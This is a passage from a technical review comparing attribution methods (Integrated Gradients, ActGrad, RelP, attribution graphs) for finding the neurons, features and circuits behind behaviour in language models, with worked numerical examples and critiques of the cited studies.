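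Cao and colleagues compared several attribution methods for scoring the links between layers. Integrated Gradients had the highest average correlation with the effects of removal, and Gradient SHAP, a related method, did about as well. The other methods included the gradient alone and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The comparison didn't include ActGrad, so it doesn't show whether Integrated Gradients did better than the gradient alone because it averages along a path or because it multiplies by the activation.

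For a link across a single layer, the path may matter very little. Suppose the higher unit is $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_i w_i h_i + b)$ and is active. ActGrad gives each lower unit a score of $w_i h_i$. Integrated Gradients from zero gives $f\,w_i h_i$, where $f$ is the fraction of the straight line on which the ReLU is on. If the weighted sum is 4 and the bias is −1, the ReLU turns on a quarter of the way along the line, so $f$ is 0.75 and the scores sum to the correct activation of 3. Because $f$ is the same for every lower unit, both methods rank the units in the same order. The two rankings can differ after summing over positions and patches, or when a link crosses several layers, as many in ResNet-50 do.

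## Neurons and features in language models

Language model researchers use contribution scores mainly to find individual neurons behind one kind of behaviour, such as recalling a fact, and to find circuits. A circuit is a small set of connected units that can produce a behaviour largely without the rest of the model.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that BERT uses to recall facts. They gave the model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored the MLP neurons at the position of the gap. The version of BERT they used has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. The target was the probability of the correct answer, and the baseline was zero.

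For each fact, they calculated Integrated Gradients scores for about nine differently worded sentences. On each sentence they kept the neurons that scored at least 20 percent of the highest score. They then discarded any neuron that did not recur across most of the wordings, since it might respond to grammar or phrasing and not to the fact. As a comparison, they repeated the procedure with activation as the score:

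| | Integrated Gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons found per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same type | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different types | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability with the neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability with the neurons doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Selecting neurons by activation mostly found ones that are active for many facts and have little effect on any of them. The neurons found with Integrated Gradients were also more selective on sentences from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first.

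Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts by changing the outgoing weights of these neurons. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

These results show that the scores identify neurons that affect the answer. They don't show that four neurons store a fact, because the correct answer kept about 71 percent of its probability on average without them. They also don't show that integration was necessary, because the comparison did not include ActGrad.

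### One neuron at a time or a whole layer

The formula that Dai and colleagues give for neuron $j$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h_j)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $P(v)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $v$ and the rest of the model runs as usual. Only one neuron moves in this formula, so the score equals the effect of ablating that neuron, $P(h_j) - P(0)$.

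Dai and colleagues report an average running time of 13.3 seconds per fact, which suggests that their software did not move each neuron separately. Doing so for all 36,864 neurons, in 20 steps and for nine sentences, would take about 6.6 million forward and backward passes per fact, or about 500,000 a second. Moving all the neurons in a layer together takes 2,160 passes, or about 160 a second, which is realistic. Their software therefore almost certainly computed straight-line hidden IG, one layer at a time.

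*knowledge neurons* is an open-source replication of the method. According to its documentation, a full run over the same collection of facts takes about a day on a good graphics card. Changing the neurons one at a time would instead require about 187 billion passes. The replication's results for suppression and amplification were broadly similar, although suppressing neurons had slightly more effect on unrelated facts.

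The difference matters when several neurons support the same answer. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, so that the probability of the correct one is a sigmoid of the difference between their logits. Two neurons each add 4 to this difference, which would otherwise be −2. The probability is then 0.998 with both neurons, 0.881 with one and 0.119 with neither. With zero as the baseline, the scores for each neuron are:

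| Score | Target: probability | Target: logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| ActGrad | 0.01 | 4 |
| Ablation of one neuron | 0.12 | 4 |
| Straight-line hidden IG | 0.44 | 4 |

The formula as printed would give each neuron 0.12, while moving all the neurons in the layer together gives 0.44. ActGrad gives almost zero because the probability is already close to 1 and can hardly rise further. All three methods agree when the target is the logit difference, so integration was needed partly because the chosen target was a probability.

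*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* cites computation as an obstacle to applying Integrated Gradients to models with millions of neurons. This rules out the method if each neuron needs a separate integration path, but not if all the neurons in a layer are varied together along one path.

### Are they really about knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. They traced the choice between singular and plural determiners, such as "this" and "these", to two neurons. If the method finds neurons for a rule of grammar as readily as for a fact such as the capital of Ireland, then finding neurons for facts is not evidence of a special store of knowledge. Editing the neurons changed the probabilities considerably, but often not enough to change which word the model preferred.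 Niu and colleagues conclude that the theory of knowledge neurons oversimplifies how models express facts.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) challenges the assumption that each fact has its own fixed set of neurons. It proposes that the relevant neurons depend on the query, so differently worded questions about the same fact may use different neurons. Dai and colleagues' filter would hide this variation because it keeps only neurons that recur across wordings.

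Both criticisms concern how the scores are interpreted, not how they are calculated. A neuron can contribute to the answer "Dublin" on nine sentences without storing the fact. It might respond to any question about a capital, or pass on information that earlier layers have retrieved.

### Neurons that judge relevance

In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) used conductance to study MonoBERT, a search model that reads a query and a passage together and classifies the passage as relevant or non-relevant. They scored the outputs of all the model's linear layers, including those inside attention, and summed each unit's conductance over the tokens.

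They looked for a baseline input that removed the model's preference between the two labels. They measured this preference as the probability of the correct label minus that of the other, averaged over 1,000 examples. Replacing only the query with padding tokens left the difference at 1, the same as for the original text. Replacing every token with a vector of zeros reduced it to 0.67, and replacing every token with padding reduced it to 0.21. They chose full padding because it was the most neutral option they tried, although the remaining 0.21 means that the contributions do not account for the whole preference.

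They then set the highest-scoring units to zero and measured the fall in nDCG@10, a measure of how well the model ranks the top ten results. The units came from scores on MSMARCO, the collection of web searches on which the model was trained. The table shows the percentage fall on MSMARCO and the average fall on five collections about other subjects:

| Units set to zero | MSMARCO, top 0.1% | Other subjects, top 0.1% | MSMARCO, top 1% | Other subjects, top 1% |
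|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores for "non-relevant" | 42.9 | 35.6 | 52.1 | 48.4 |
| Highest scores for "relevant" | 4.9 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Random units from the same layers | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

Removing about 200 units, or 0.1 percent, severely damaged the rankings, but only if they were the units that mark a passage as non-relevant, possibly because each test list contained one relevant passage and 20 others, so the model mostly had to reject passages. Vast and colleagues expected the most important units to be those that scored highly on every dataset, yet removing these had a much smaller effect. This may be partly because fewer units score highly on every dataset than on any single one, so fewer were removed.

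Vast and colleagues also report a separate set of neurons for subjects outside the training data. Some of their evidence is weak. The number of important units shared by all the datasets on other subjects fell when they added MSMARCO to the comparison, but adding a dataset can never increase that number. Their comparison of pairs of datasets avoids this problem, but it shows a clear separation only after they leave out two datasets.

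As with knowledge neurons, the experiment shows that an integrated score finds units that matter. However, random units are an easy baseline to beat, and the experiment did not test whether a single gradient would have found the same units as the integrated score.

### Finding circuits

To find a circuit, researchers score every unit or connection, keep those with the highest scores, ablate the rest and check whether the model still behaves as before. The score usually measures the difference between two prompts. For a connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, attribution patching gives

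$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial (\text{input to } v)} ,$$

which is ActGrad applied to the part of $u$'s output that $v$ reads. Syed and colleagues found that this estimate, averaged over their tasks, recovered known circuits better than a slower method that tested connections one by one.

The gradient is useless for some targets, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original output probabilities and its probabilities after a change. This divergence is zero for the unmodified model and positive after any change, so the unmodified model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every unit therefore gets an ActGrad score of zero, however important it is. Hanna and colleagues developed a variant, EAP-IG, that averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. Only the point at the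 original prompt has a zero gradient, so the average can still distinguish the units.

EAP-IG found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better than those from ordinary attribution patching, even though both methods found many of the same components. This is some of the best evidence that integration can help in a language model. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares ways of finding circuits on shared tasks, and EAP-IG was among the strongest methods in their results.

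### Scoring learned features

Marks and colleagues extended circuit finding to features learned by sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders in CODEC learn patterns in contributions, but these ones learn patterns in the activations themselves. They approximate a vector of activations $r$ as

$$r = \sum_k f_k\,d_k + b + e ,$$

where $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, $d_k$ is the direction in which it writes, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Since $r$ changes by $d_k$ for each unit of $f_k$, the chain rule gives

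$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_k} = d_k\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial r} .$$

If the gradient with respect to $r$ is $(2, -1)$ and a feature has a strength of 5 and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, its ActGrad score is $5 \times (1.2 - 0.8) = 2$. The same calculation gives a score for $e$. A large one means that the features leave out something the model uses, so Marks and colleagues allow the circuit to include $e$ as an extra unit.

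A more accurate version replaces the single gradient with the average gradient at points between the feature's values on the two prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives the formula and applies it to neurons as well as features. As with knowledge neurons, the notation suggests that only one unit's activation changes at a time. If so, the score would equal the exact effect of patching that unit. But the researchers used ten backward passes, far too few to change hundreds of thousands of neurons separately.

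They tested the scores on the agreement of subject and verb. One prompt might be "The parents", which should lead to "are", and its partner "The parent", which should lead to "is". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb. The target was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose the units and 40 new pairs to test them, replacing every unit outside the circuit with its mean. If $m$ is the average logit difference, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

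$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units ablated. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the ratio close to zero. This second test, which the paper calls completeness, has nothing to do with whether contributions add up. It detects circuits that are sufficient for the behaviour but leave behind another set of units that can also produce it.

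### Changing the backward pass

Another way to avoid misleading gradients is to replace the nonlinear parts of the model with linear ones that give the same output for the prompt being studied. Relevance patching, or RelP, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs the ordinary model forward and changes only the backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses these rules for Llama 3.1:

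| Operation | Formula | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $r_i / \sqrt{\varepsilon + \overline{r^2}}$ | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| SiLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | Treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | Treat the attention weights $A_{qk}$ as constants |
| Product of two branches | $g \cdot u$ | Halve the gradient of each branch |

The score is still the activation, or its difference from a baseline, times a gradient. A neuron in Llama multiplies one number that has passed through SiLU by another that has not. Suppose the first number is 1 before SiLU and the second is 2. The neuron's activation is then $0.731 \times 2 = 1.462$. With ordinary gradients, the two inputs get scores of 1.855 and 1.462, which sum to more than twice the activation. With the altered rules, each input gets 0.731, and the scores sum to the activation.

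Two of these rules amount to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, with the integral worked out in advance. The average slope of SiLU between 0 and $x$ is its rise divided by the distance, $x\,\sigma(x)/x = \sigma(x)$, which is the constant that RelP uses. For a product of two branches, moving both in a straight line from zero gives each branch half the product, as the last rule does. RelP can therefore correct in one backward pass for some of the nonlinearities that Integrated Gradients handles by summing over many steps.

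The other two rules change what the score measures. In the normalisation example with activations $(1, 1)$, the target was the first activation divided by the root mean square of both. With the divisor held constant, the scores are 1 and 0. They have the correct sum and avoid the extreme values of straight-line hidden IG. But the second unit scores 0 even though it enlarges the divisor and removing it would raise the target by 0.41.

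RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it misses the effect a unit has by changing them. Suppose a head gives a token the weight $\sigma(h)$, the token contributes 3 to the output at a weight of 1, and $h = 2$. The output is 2.64, and setting $h$ to zero lowers it to 1.5, but RelP gives $h$ a score of zero.

The argument for the SiLU rule is also weaker when the baseline is a second prompt. If an input is 2 on one prompt and 1 on the other, SiLU's output changes by 1.03. RelP estimates 0.88, because it uses the average slope between 0 and 2. The ordinary gradient at 2 gives 1.09, which is closer. RelP's rules therefore do not guarantee a better estimate of a small change between prompts, and evidence for their value has to come from experiments on the whole model.

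### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic used a similar simplification in 2025 to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other on one prompt. They replaced the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a sparse set of features, and in the cross-layer version a feature can write to several later layers. They also held the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt.

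The only nonlinear step left is the one that determines each feature's own activation. The input to feature $t$ before this step is therefore an ordinary weighted sum:

$$u_t = b_t + \sum_s f_s\,W_{st} ,$$

where $f_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, $W_{st}$ is the total strength of its direct routes to $t$, and $b_t$ covers the constants. The full graph also includes terms for the prompt's tokens and for the errors of the transcoders. $W_{st}$ is the derivative of $u_t$ with respect to $f_s$ when the other features stay fixed, so $f_s W_{st}$ is activation times gradient. Here it is exact, and no integration is necessary. Counting only direct routes also avoids the double counting that occurs when scores from several layers are added together.

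The attributions are exact only for the simplified model on that prompt. In the original model, removing a feature can redirect attention, change a normalization divisor or switch on another feature, and the graph does not capture these effects. The transcoders can also reproduce the MLPs' outputs using different computations from the model's own. Each arrow in the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it requires changing the corresponding activations in that model.

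### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers adopted learned features because they believed individual neurons were too entangled to give small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that this belief came partly from measuring the wrong units and partly from the scoring method.

Earlier comparisons had treated the elements of the MLP's output as its neurons. Each element mixes the activations of many neurons, because the MLP multiplies the activations by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. One active neuron can change every element of the output, so a circuit needs many elements to represent it. Using the activations before this multiplication made circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. With Integrated Gradients, these circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features.

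RelP removed the remaining difference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both the faithfulness test and the test of what remains without the circuit. That is a tiny fraction of the available units, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons and each one counts separately at each token position. RelP beat ten-step Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten. It helped only slightly for features of the MLP output and not at all for features of the residual stream.

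The researchers ran these tests on the original model, so RelP did not gain an advantage from its own simplifications. They report that RelP does best among the attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The result for neurons held with a baseline of zero instead of a matched prompt, which matters because most real text has no natural matching prompt. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

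Subject–verb agreement is a simple task with two possible answers, so 200 neurons may not be typical. The researchers also studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. This matches what Anthropic had found with transcoder features, but using neurons doesn't require training a separate network or accounting for its errors.

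*do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, also scored the neurons of a small Gemma model, multiplying each neuron's change in activation by the gradient. The peaks of the highest-ranked neurons, measured in standard deviations, were about 93 percent higher than the average over all neurons. The author suggests that such scores might partly replace a learned dictionary of features. But this score favours neurons whose activations vary a lot, so we should expect high peaks even if the neurons have no clear meaning.

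### When integration helps

RelP's backward pass corrects for several nonlinearities, so its success does not show that an ordinary gradient is enough. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) directly compared ordinary gradients with Integrated Gradients in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They wanted to know which steps in a model's written reasoning are necessary for its answer.

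One study measured the influence of one step on a later one by adding up the probabilities of the later step's tokens and taking the gradient of that sum with respect to the embeddings of the earlier step's tokens. This gives scores for inputs rather than hidden units. The study tried deleting the least influential steps first, and accepted a deletion only if the model could still reach the correct answer at least four times out of five and the remaining text was still something the model could plausibly have written. A better ranking of the steps should leave fewer of them after these deletions.

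For a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems, the remaining steps, as a percentage of those needed to reach the answer in the original reasoning, were:

| Method used to rank steps | Steps remaining |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 5 points | 26.1% |
| Gradient | 27.8% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% |
| Random order | 30.0% |
| Ranking by another language model | 41.6% |

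Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for the three gradient methods across five models. Integrated Gradients left slightly fewer steps, but they judged the improvement too small to justify the extra computation and used the plain gradient.

That was a reasonable choice for their purpose, but the test is not very sensitive to ranking quality. Even a random order came within four percentage points of the best method, because the procedure checks every deletion before accepting it. The averages for this model cover about 121 problems, and each has a standard error of more than one point, so the small differences between the gradient methods could be due to chance.

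Integration helps more clearly when the gradient at the actual state is close to zero for a known reason, as when the target is a confident probability or a divergence from the original output. It can also help when two prompts produce very different activations, as in the attribution patching experiments on Pythia-410M. If the target is a logit difference and the activations change little, one gradient is often enough to choose units for exact testing. The studies of knowledge neurons and retrieval models compared integration only with activation or random selection, so they do not show how often it would choose better units than a single gradient.
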